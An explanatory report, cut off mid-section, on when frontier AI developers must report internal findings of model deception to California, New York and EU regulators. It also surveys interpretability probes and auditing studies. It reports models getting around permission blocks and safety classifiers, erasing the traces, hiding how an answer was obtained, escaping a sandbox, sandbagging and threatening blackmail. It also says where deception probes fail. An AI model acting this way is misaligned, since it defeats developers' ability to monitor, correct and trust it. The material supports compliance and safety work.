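# Legal duties to report concerning internal AI model findings to regulators

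## The three laws and whom they bind

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour, and sometimes find that a model deceives the people overseeing it or pursues a hidden objective, meaning a goal it does not disclose when asked or tested. The company then has to work out whether the law requires it to tell a public authority, which authority, and how soon. Three laws are relevant: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and the European Union's AI Act. Each covers only certain developers and models and ties its duties to particular events, dates or risks, so none requires a developer to report every instance of deception.

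Small differences in the facts change the legal result, so it helps to have a fixed example. Suppose the safety team reports to management at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027. The company earned well over $500 million in 2026. Its model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, went on sale in California, New York and the EU in late 2026, and also does work inside the company. The team's evidence could take four forms:

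- **Finding A.** Researchers use interpretability (methods that read a model's internal computations instead of only its outputs) and see a signal of concealment. Nobody has seen the model misbehave.
- **Finding B.** The model deceives its testers in a test built to elicit deception.
- **Finding C.** The model deceives the company's monitoring during ordinary internal use, with no harm outside the company.
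- **Finding D.** The model does the same as in Finding C, but its actions reach a third party's computer systems and damage them.

### When the laws apply

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, relying on a client alert from another firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, dates her signature of those amendments to 27 March 2026. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it with a new one, so descriptions of the RAISE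 Act from 2025 are unreliable. The official code page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so a developer with a finding about one of those models would still be in the grace period in February 2027. The grace period does not cover the company in the example, which released its model in late 2026.

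### Which developers and models

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for the fuller set of duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Territorial link | No express clause | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Provider places the model on the EU market |
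| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | An office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS) | AI Office of the European Commission |

Both state laws regulate "frontier models". The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A foundation model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

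A finding can also come from a model still in training, and neither statute settles whether such a model counts as a frontier model before it passes the compute threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than that number. If a partly trained model deceives its overseers at 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about foundation models below the threshold. Even so, a cautious developer would not want to rely on the definition's past tense to justify not reporting.

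The revenue test then separates "large" frontier developers from the rest. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, which is 2026 for a finding made in February 2027. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner, so a small laboratory counts as large if its corporate group exceeds the threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the increase in the threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opposition concerns.

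In New York, the duties to register with the state and publish a safety framework apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Every frontier developer must report incidents in both New York and California, whatever its revenue, though the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* therefore overstates the revenue test when it describes the law as one for companies above $500 million. The company in the example is large and has all of these duties.

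New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the act applies. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and exempts the Empire AI consortium.

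The EU rules bind any "provider" that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and add stricter duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so any model that counts as a frontier model in California also meets the EU presumption, while a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations meets only the EU one.

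Both state laws cover a developer because it trains a model, whether or not it releases the model. Recital 97 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, indicates that the duties for models should not apply where a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that had never released its model could therefore argue that it was exempt under the AI Act, but it could not make that argument under either state law. The question does not arise in the example because the model is already on sale in the EU.

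### Who receives the reports

In California, reports go to OES, the state's emergency-management agency. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit them confidentially. In New York, they go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within DFS, the state's financial regulator. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, whose appointment Hochul announced about three months before the law's start date. On 1 February 2027 the act will have been in force for a month, so a developer in doubt will have little past practice to consult. In the EU, reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission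 that supervises them.

Reporting to one of these bodies does not satisfy the duty to report to another. Both state laws provide that their obligations apply in addition to those under other laws, so a developer may have to report the same facts three times, on three timetables and under three definitions.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

Much of the American scheme depends on one term. California and New York use the same definition of "catastrophic risk", as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property worth over $1 billion damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident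 in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item is the closest to deception, but evasion alone does not satisfy the definition. A developer still has to consider whether the evasion could foreseeably contribute to harm on the statutory scale. Harms from separate incidents are not added together, so fifty intrusions costing $30 million each would fall far short of the threshold, even though they total $1.5 billion. But because the definition concerns risk, it can be met before anyone has died or any money has been lost. In Finding D, the damage to the third party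 might be $5 million, and the developer would still have to consider how much harm the same conduct could do in worse circumstances.

The exclusions are narrow. A model's output does not count if the public could already find much the same information somewhere other than in a foundation model. The definition also leaves out lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of equity is not a loss of property, so a $10 billion drop in a developer's market value after news of a deceptive model would not count.

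The AI Act defines "systemic risk" without such numbers. Under Article 3, it is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. This definition is broader and vaguer than that of catastrophic risk. For example, a model that manipulated millions of users without injuring any of them could pose a systemic risk but not a catastrophic one.

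The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act, makes the term more concrete. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model's deception of its overseers is directly relevant to that risk.

### Reports, publications and the calendar

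A finding can trigger a duty to report to a regulator without triggering a duty to publish. Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers send incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use to the state in confidence, and California exempts both from its public records law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use risk assessments, but the California Assembly committee's analysis notes that confidential summaries replaced this requirement. The public may therefore learn of an internal finding only through the anonymized, aggregated reports on incidents that OES must produce annually from 1 January 2027 and DIGIT from 1 January 2028.

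New York plainly meant to give the same protection, but S. 8828 appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the state's freedom-of-information law, although the duty to submit those reports is in section 1422.

Regulators also see different versions of these frameworks. A developer in California or New York may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law requires it to send the full version to the state by default. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office complete, unredacted access to their framework within five business days of confirming it, according to the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

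The confidential reports are of two kinds, incident reports and periodic risk reports. An incident report follows an event and has a short deadline. The American laws require one after a "critical safety incident", which includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Under the AI Act, the event is a "serious incident", which is defined by a list of harms. A periodic risk report is due whether or not anything has gone wrong. Large developers in California and New York must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months unless another reasonable schedule applies. The EU's nearest counterpart is the Model Report, in which a signatory of the Code's safety chapter explains to the AI Office why it judges a model's risks acceptable. The signatory submits it before release and updates it when the risks change. Finding A may therefore involve no incident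 and still change what the company must write in its next summary or Model Report.

### Federal law and pending changes

As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and press coverage mentioned no court ruling that had. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the main attempts at preemption as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, "none of them a statute". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation on 2 December.

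The bill most likely to change this is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or risk disclosure. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would instead let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte.

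California and New York are considering stricter rules. Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that include state-set safety standards and wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill would extend coverage to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Both remain proposals. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, about four weeks before the date in the example.

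## What an internal finding can show

"The model is deceptive" is too vague a description to settle a reporting question, because the three laws attach their duties to narrower facts. A company holding one of the findings in the running example should start with four questions:

1. Did the model do something, or does the evidence show only a disposition, meaning something the model might do?
2. Did the conduct occur in a test built to elicit it?
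3. Were the developer's own controls or monitoring the target?
4. Did anyone outside the company suffer harm?

Conduct, setting and target matter most for incident reports in California and New York, because both states exclude deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Harm matters most for serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act.

| | Conduct | Test built to elicit it | Developer's controls or monitoring the target | Harm outside the company |
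|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A (internal signal of concealment) | None seen | No conduct to place | Unknown | None known |
| Finding B (deception in a test) | Yes | Yes | Only within the test | None |
| Finding C (deception of monitoring in ordinary internal use) | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Finding D (the same, with damage to a third party) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Real cases are less tidy than the table. A hidden objective is a disposition that a model could hold for months without acting on it, but a false answer to a direct question is already conduct, even if nothing follows from it. If the team with Finding A asks the model whether it is hiding something and the model falsely says no, the team now has Finding B, which is conduct in a test that the team set up.

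The question about tests is hard when a model does more than the test required. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic built the test to elicit the escape, but it is hard to argue that it also meant to elicit the posting. A company should therefore answer the question for each act rather than once for the whole session. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began inside a cybersecurity evaluation, raises the same problem.

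The team should note exactly which person or system received the false information, and whether the role of that person or system included overseeing the model. When a developer uses a model internally, the model's users are employees, so a lie to a user is also, loosely, a lie to the developer, but an employee who asked for a sales forecast is not monitoring the model.

Harm often takes longest to establish. A company may at first know that its model reached someone else's server but not what the model did there. Until someone has checked, the accurate entry for harm is "none known".

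### How researchers obtain a signal of concealment

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. Interpretability researchers have two main ways to look for patterns in these activations that accompany concealment.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers, record the activation vector *h* for each, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is close to 1 for deceptive answers and close to 0 for honest ones (σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1). They then run the probe on new text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) inserted a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's answer, supplied first "Yes." and then "No." as the reply,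 and used the difference between the two scores. This subtraction removes whatever the surrounding text contributes to both.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of components, called features. Researchers name each feature after the kind of text that activates it most strongly. Anthropic used features for concepts such as deception to screen transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. It flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activation fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. An automated pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

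A threshold set at the 99th percentile of ordinary transcripts will flag about one in a hundred of them, even if no model ever conceals anything. If Finding A is one such flag, it is the normal output of a screening system. It becomes more serious once someone has ruled out the harmless explanations.

Even a genuine activation can be ambiguous. In one internal session, a safety classifier blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from giving a script a dangerous permission. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned a workaround. Features related to secrecy and policy violation activated as it wrote the plan. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model that describes activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of bypassing a check,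 not a belief that doing so was wrong. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can make up details, and relies on it mainly when the same concept recurs across several positions in the text.

### How far to trust it

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging about detection but shows much less about false alarms, because the experiment did not include harmless models designed to look suspicious.

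*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could distinguish sandbagging models, which conceal what they can do during an evaluation, from harmless ones. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and deception probes. It classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. The probes did point to one sandbagger across many tasks, but they also reacted to innocent quirks such as double negatives. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. The researchers acknowledge that five models and one team are too few to yield an error rate, and the models' makers were trying to mislead the investigators. Still,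 a company that reported every alarm of this quality would send regulators many false ones.

*AuditBench* uses a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had been trained not to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate varied text for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Success fell to 22.3% with one tool that pushed a model's activations towards honesty. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models altered in this way often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which misled the investigator. A team with Finding A should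 therefore be wary of a confession obtained by altering the model's activations.

### Two tests of lie detectors

The most relevant question for Finding A is whether a probe can tell when a model is lying about itself. Two studies from 2026 used some of the same models but reached rather different answers.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) starts from a weakness in earlier work. A model trained to state a falsehood might come to believe it or repeat it by reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models that acknowledged a hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. One of them fabricated academic citations on AI safety and denied doing so.

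The researchers then compared lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers simply instructed models to lie, the detectors that did not read the written reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 specially trained models, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but might still help as one tool among several.

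Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported much better results. They trained probes on more than 150,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which Cooney's team had built. They asked each model about the goal it had and about goals it did not have, so the same denial was a lie in the first case and true in the second.

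The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. It was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, and 81% and 83% for two others. It was 63% for the eighth, a model trained to underperform at mathematics, but rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that without the example the model did not believe it had the goal.

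The improvement is probably real, but AUROC measures ranking and does not require choosing a threshold, so these percentages are not directly comparable with balanced accuracy. The FAR.AI team also kept only lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had also flagged. This excludes lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, the ones a company with only an internal signal would most want to catch. A much simpler measure, the model's relative probability of admitting or denying that it had lied, did about as well as the probe, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8%.

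If a probe flags nothing in one setting, that is also only weak evidence about other settings. One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense "believe" it has no such goal when it is dealing with free users.

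Researchers implanted the hidden behaviour in all these models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to naturally occurring ones.

### False alarms and missed cases

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

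What an alarm means also depends on how common deception is. Let *p* be the share of runs that are deceptive, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest runs that it flags. The probability that a flagged run is deceptive is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the probe catches 18.9% of deceptive runs (*s* = 0.189) and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones (*f* = 0.01), and that one run in a thousand is deceptive. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches about 19 of them. It also flags 999 honest runs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If one run in ten were deceptive, about 68% of its alarms would be correct. A company therefore cannot judge how strong the evidence in Finding A is from the probe's score alone. It also needs an estimate of how often its model deceives anyone, and it may not have a good one.

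A probe meant to detect deception may have learned to detect something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if researchers fit a probe only on situations where the true answer is also the one the task prescribes, the data cannot reveal whether the probe detects the true answer or the prescribed one. A probe can also fail because its training data is too uniform. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) restored near-perfect detection on unfamiliar writing styles by training probes on more varied styles. A probe trained only on short chats may be unreliable in a six-hour coding session.

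A probe can also miss a dangerous model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behaviour, one of which rationalised its hostility. A probe on the middle layers had a detection rate of 96% for the openly deceptive model but 21% for the one that rationalised, lower than the 33% for the honest baseline. The absence of a signal therefore does not show that a model is safe, and the company should not treat it as resolving Finding B, C or D, where there is conduct to explain.

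### What Anthropic disclosed in April 2026

Developers already hold findings of this kind. Anthropic reported that, in rare instances, early versions of Mythos Preview took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. In one internal session, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, found a way round the restriction and designed its workaround to erase itself afterwards. In another, it was told not to read records containing the answer to its task, but an overly broad search accidentally exposed the answer. The model submitted that figure without disclosing how it had obtained it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

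Interpretability helped Anthropic understand both episodes. In the second, no worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident. Features related to cheating activated once the answer had appeared, and features related to avoiding suspicion activated as the model chose its margin of error. But Anthropic had already observed the conduct and used the internal evidence to help explain it, whereas a company with Finding A has only the internal evidence.

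Anthropic estimated that the cover-ups occurred in under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing. Its automated monitoring found clear examples in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. It was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no unrelated hidden goal. A finding of deception therefore does not establish a hidden objective, and the company should record the two separately.

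On the four questions, both episodes were conduct in internal sessions and neither account mentions harm to an outsider, but the target is debatable. The misleading margin of error was aimed at whoever would check the answer, and that person may not have been overseeing the model. The self-erasing workaround bypassed a restriction on the model and removed the traces, so it is closer to Finding C.

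### From Finding A to Finding C

More interpretability work alone cannot turn Finding A into Finding C, because Finding C requires evidence of conduct. A new test built to elicit deception would produce Finding B at most. The evidence for Finding C has to come from records of ordinary internal use, and it may have been there for weeks before the signal appeared.

The team can start with the session that produced the signal and check whether the model was reading about deception or writing fiction. It can then compare the model's reports to the company's monitoring system with logs of the model's commands, file changes and network connections. If the model reported during ordinary use that it had run a required security check, but the logs show that it skipped the check, the report was a false statement to the monitoring system.

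The team still has to separate deception from error. The clearest evidence is a transcript that contains the truth, for example an earlier message telling the model that the check had not run. Hollinsworth and colleagues restricted their training data to such falsehoods because anyone can label them without guessing what the model believes. If the transcript does not contain the truth, the interpretability signal becomes more useful as supporting evidence that the model knew. The team should also search other sessions for the same pattern to learn how often it occurs and whether it ever reached a third party, which would point towards Finding D.

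A test can still help with this search. If the model deceives its testers only when a task is close to failing, the team can start with internal logs from similar situations. It should keep the test results separate from what it finds in the logs, though, because they come from different settings.

### Recording when the company learned what

The legal deadlines depend on when the developer learned of an incident, so a record of the investigation needs times as well as conclusions. Suppose that the company in the example begins with Finding A and the evidence develops like this:

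| Time | What the team learned | State of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February 2027, 09:00 | A concealment feature passed its threshold in an internal coding session on Friday 29 January | Finding A |
| Monday, 14:30 | A researcher reads the transcript and rules out fiction and reading about deception | Finding A, better supported |
| Tuesday 2 February, 11:00 | An engineer finds that the model told the monitor it had run a check that the log shows it skipped | Probably Finding C |
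| Tuesday, 16:00 | A second engineer confirms that the log is complete and that the session was not a test | Finding C |

The model acted on Friday, but the company could not have reported it then because nobody knew. Whether the reporting period starts at 11:00 or 16:00 on Tuesday depends on the wording of each law. A company that recorded only the 16:00 confirmation would have trouble showing what it knew at 11:00, and a regulator might suspect that it had waited for certainty to gain time.

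Each entry in the record should name the person who learned the fact and describe what was observed. An early entry might say "Concealment feature above the 99th percentile at step 212." It would not yet be accurate to write "The model deceived our monitor," and an email containing that sentence could later be taken as the moment of discovery. The record should also include any doubts and the name of whoever raised them.

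The team should also save the exact version of the model, the transcript, the activations, and the probe or feature with its threshold. Developers often retrain and replace internal models, and nobody can repeat the measurement without the original version. Small choices can also change the result. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation.

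## Incident reports in California and New York

A developer has to file an incident report in California or New York only after a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's S. 8828 define the term in the same words. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Compromised weights: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
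2. Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control: the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The model must do so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and its conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

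Only a deception incident can occur before anyone has suffered harm. The other three types require different kinds and amounts of harm. If a developer loses control of a model and this causes one person to break a wrist, the event is reportable. If the model instead destroys $900 million of property and injures nobody, the event is not a loss-of-control incident, and the damage is below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how a catastrophic risk has materialized if the harm is below the thresholds that define one, although a regulator could argue that "harm" from a catastrophic risk has no minimum of its own.

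SB 53 covered more incidents in July 2025, when, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, unauthorized access to weights counted even if nobody was hurt, and loss of control counted if it caused only financial or property damage. According to the committee's September analysis, the changes that addressed opponents' concerns included narrowing "certain categories" to events that actually result in harm. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also attributes the injury condition to the late amendments.

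Deception never had to cause harm to be reportable, but after July it had to meet the condition about catastrophic risk. Under the July draft, Finding C (deception of the developer's monitoring in ordinary internal use) would have been reportable however little danger it revealed.

### Who settles the meaning

Neither statute defines "deceptive techniques", "controls", "monitoring" or "evaluation". *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post, calls "deceptive techniques" and "loss of control" vague standards. The post is about employment lawsuits, but the same vagueness makes it hard for a developer to decide whether to report.

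As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have published an interpretation of any part of the deception definition. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page does not explain what counts as an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, treats California's implementation as still under way. New York may provide answers sooner. DFS has broad rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, while OES has no comparable power under SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

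Until then, a developer has to rely on the wording, legislative history and stated purposes of the laws. The stated purposes support different readings. One of SB 53's findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI "post-deployment", which suggests a narrow scope. Another describes it as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, which suggests a broad one. An incident report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, which gives the broad reading some further support because the legislature evidently expected some incidents to happen inside the company.

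### Deceiving the developer

To qualify, a model's deception must target its developer. The Assembly committee's September analysis describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it was a vision-impaired human who needed help with a CAPTCHA. That lie would not qualify even outside a test, because it targeted the worker. A lie that defeated only a customer's own monitoring tools would not qualify either.

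Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and deceiving the monitoring model should count under the definition, which covers the developer's "monitoring" as well as its staff. It is less clear whether deceiving an outside testing firm counts. A narrow reading would exclude it because the firm is a separate company from "the frontier developer", while a broad reading would treat a firm hired to watch the developer's model as part of the developer's monitoring. The broad reading seems better where the developer relies on the firm's results to decide what the model may do.

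A model can get around a control without deceiving anyone, for example by finding an open route past a file restriction. If it then deletes the log entry that would have revealed the route, it also acts deceptively, because it hides the route from monitoring. The workaround that Anthropic described in an early version of Mythos Preview, which erased itself afterwards, is an example of this deceptive conduct.

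An attempt to deceive is probably enough, even if it fails. The definition covers techniques that a model uses "to subvert" monitoring, which describes what the techniques are for. Requiring success would also exclude many of the cases that developers are most likely to know about. A developer could still argue that a lie which the monitoring caught at once did not "subvert" anything, and a failed attempt may be weaker evidence of catastrophic risk.

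A false report can also be a mistake, such as when a model confuses two log files and reports running a security check that it never ran. On a strict reading, the developer would need evidence that the model had the correct information and gave a false report in order to mislead. A looser reading would accept a pattern of false reports that consistently hides forbidden actions, without proof that the model had the correct information. The looser reading has some support because both statutes define an AI model as a system that may pursue "explicit or implicit objectives", and it would be strange to then require evidence of a humanlike intention.

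### Whether an internal signal is a technique

For Finding A to be a deception incident, the internal signal of concealment would itself have to be a "technique" that the model "uses".

The wording favours a narrow reading. A model may represent the idea of deceiving its monitors without acting on it, much as a person can consider lying and then tell the truth. The report form also supports this reading, because a developer must give the date of the incident and a hidden disposition has no obvious date.

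The argument for a broad reading is that the legislature wanted early warning. A government that is supposed to learn of dangerous capabilities as they emerge should not have to wait until a model has acted on one. An internal signal may also be the only evidence that a model is being deceptive, if its written output shows no sign of it.

The narrow reading is much more convincing for Finding A. The legislature wanted early warning, but it wrote a definition based on conduct. Internal activity could count as a technique in one situation. Suppose the developer monitors the model by running a probe on its activations, and finds that the model alters those activations to keep the probe from firing. The model has then interfered with the monitoring, even if its visible answers are unremarkable. The developer would still need to distinguish this from an ordinary failure of the probe, which happens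 often.

### The evaluation exception

The exception covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Finding B, deception in a test built to elicit deception, is clearly exempt, even if the result is alarming.

California's legislators knew such tests could produce disturbing results. The committee's September analysis describes a model that inserted its own code into the computer meant for its replacement, and another that indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer. It accepts that these behaviours were seen in research settings, but calls them grounds for substantial concern. The legislature kept the exception anyway, plausibly because a developer that provokes deception hundreds of times to study it would otherwise have to consider a report each time, and might run fewer tests.

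A test of hacking skill is harder to classify. Suppose the company asks its model to break into a simulated bank, and the model falsifies the log the company uses to supervise the test while successfully breaking in.

The company could argue that the exception applies because it asked the model to defeat security, hackers routinely hide their tracks, and "in the context of an evaluation" is broad enough to cover the whole session. One could reply that the legislature did not exempt all evaluations. If a test of hacking were enough, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would add almost nothing. The company designed the test to see whether the model could deceive the bank's defenders, not the company's own supervision.

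The reply is the stronger argument. The test was designed to elicit deception of the simulated defenders, which is not deception of the developer. Falsifying the supervision log is a separate act, and the exception should not cover it unless the test plan included it. The best evidence of what a test was designed to elicit is a plan the company wrote before the run. A description written after the model has done something embarrassing will be less convincing.

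A few other situations follow from the same wording:

- An open-ended audit, in which investigators look for any misbehaviour including deception, probably qualifies for the exception because eliciting deception is one of its aims.
- A test that imitates ordinary work is still a test if the model cannot tell the difference. Conversely, ordinary work does not become a test because the model thinks it is one.
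- Training is not automatically an evaluation. If a model deceives an automated grader during reinforcement learning, the developer may argue that the grader is neither a control nor monitoring. It would have trouble claiming that the training run was designed to elicit deception.
- A company cannot sensibly label all internal use "continuous evaluation", since the exception would then remove most of the duty.

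### What demonstrates increased risk

The last condition will probably decide most real cases. It requires the deception to occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the statutes give no baseline, measure or percentage for judging the increase.

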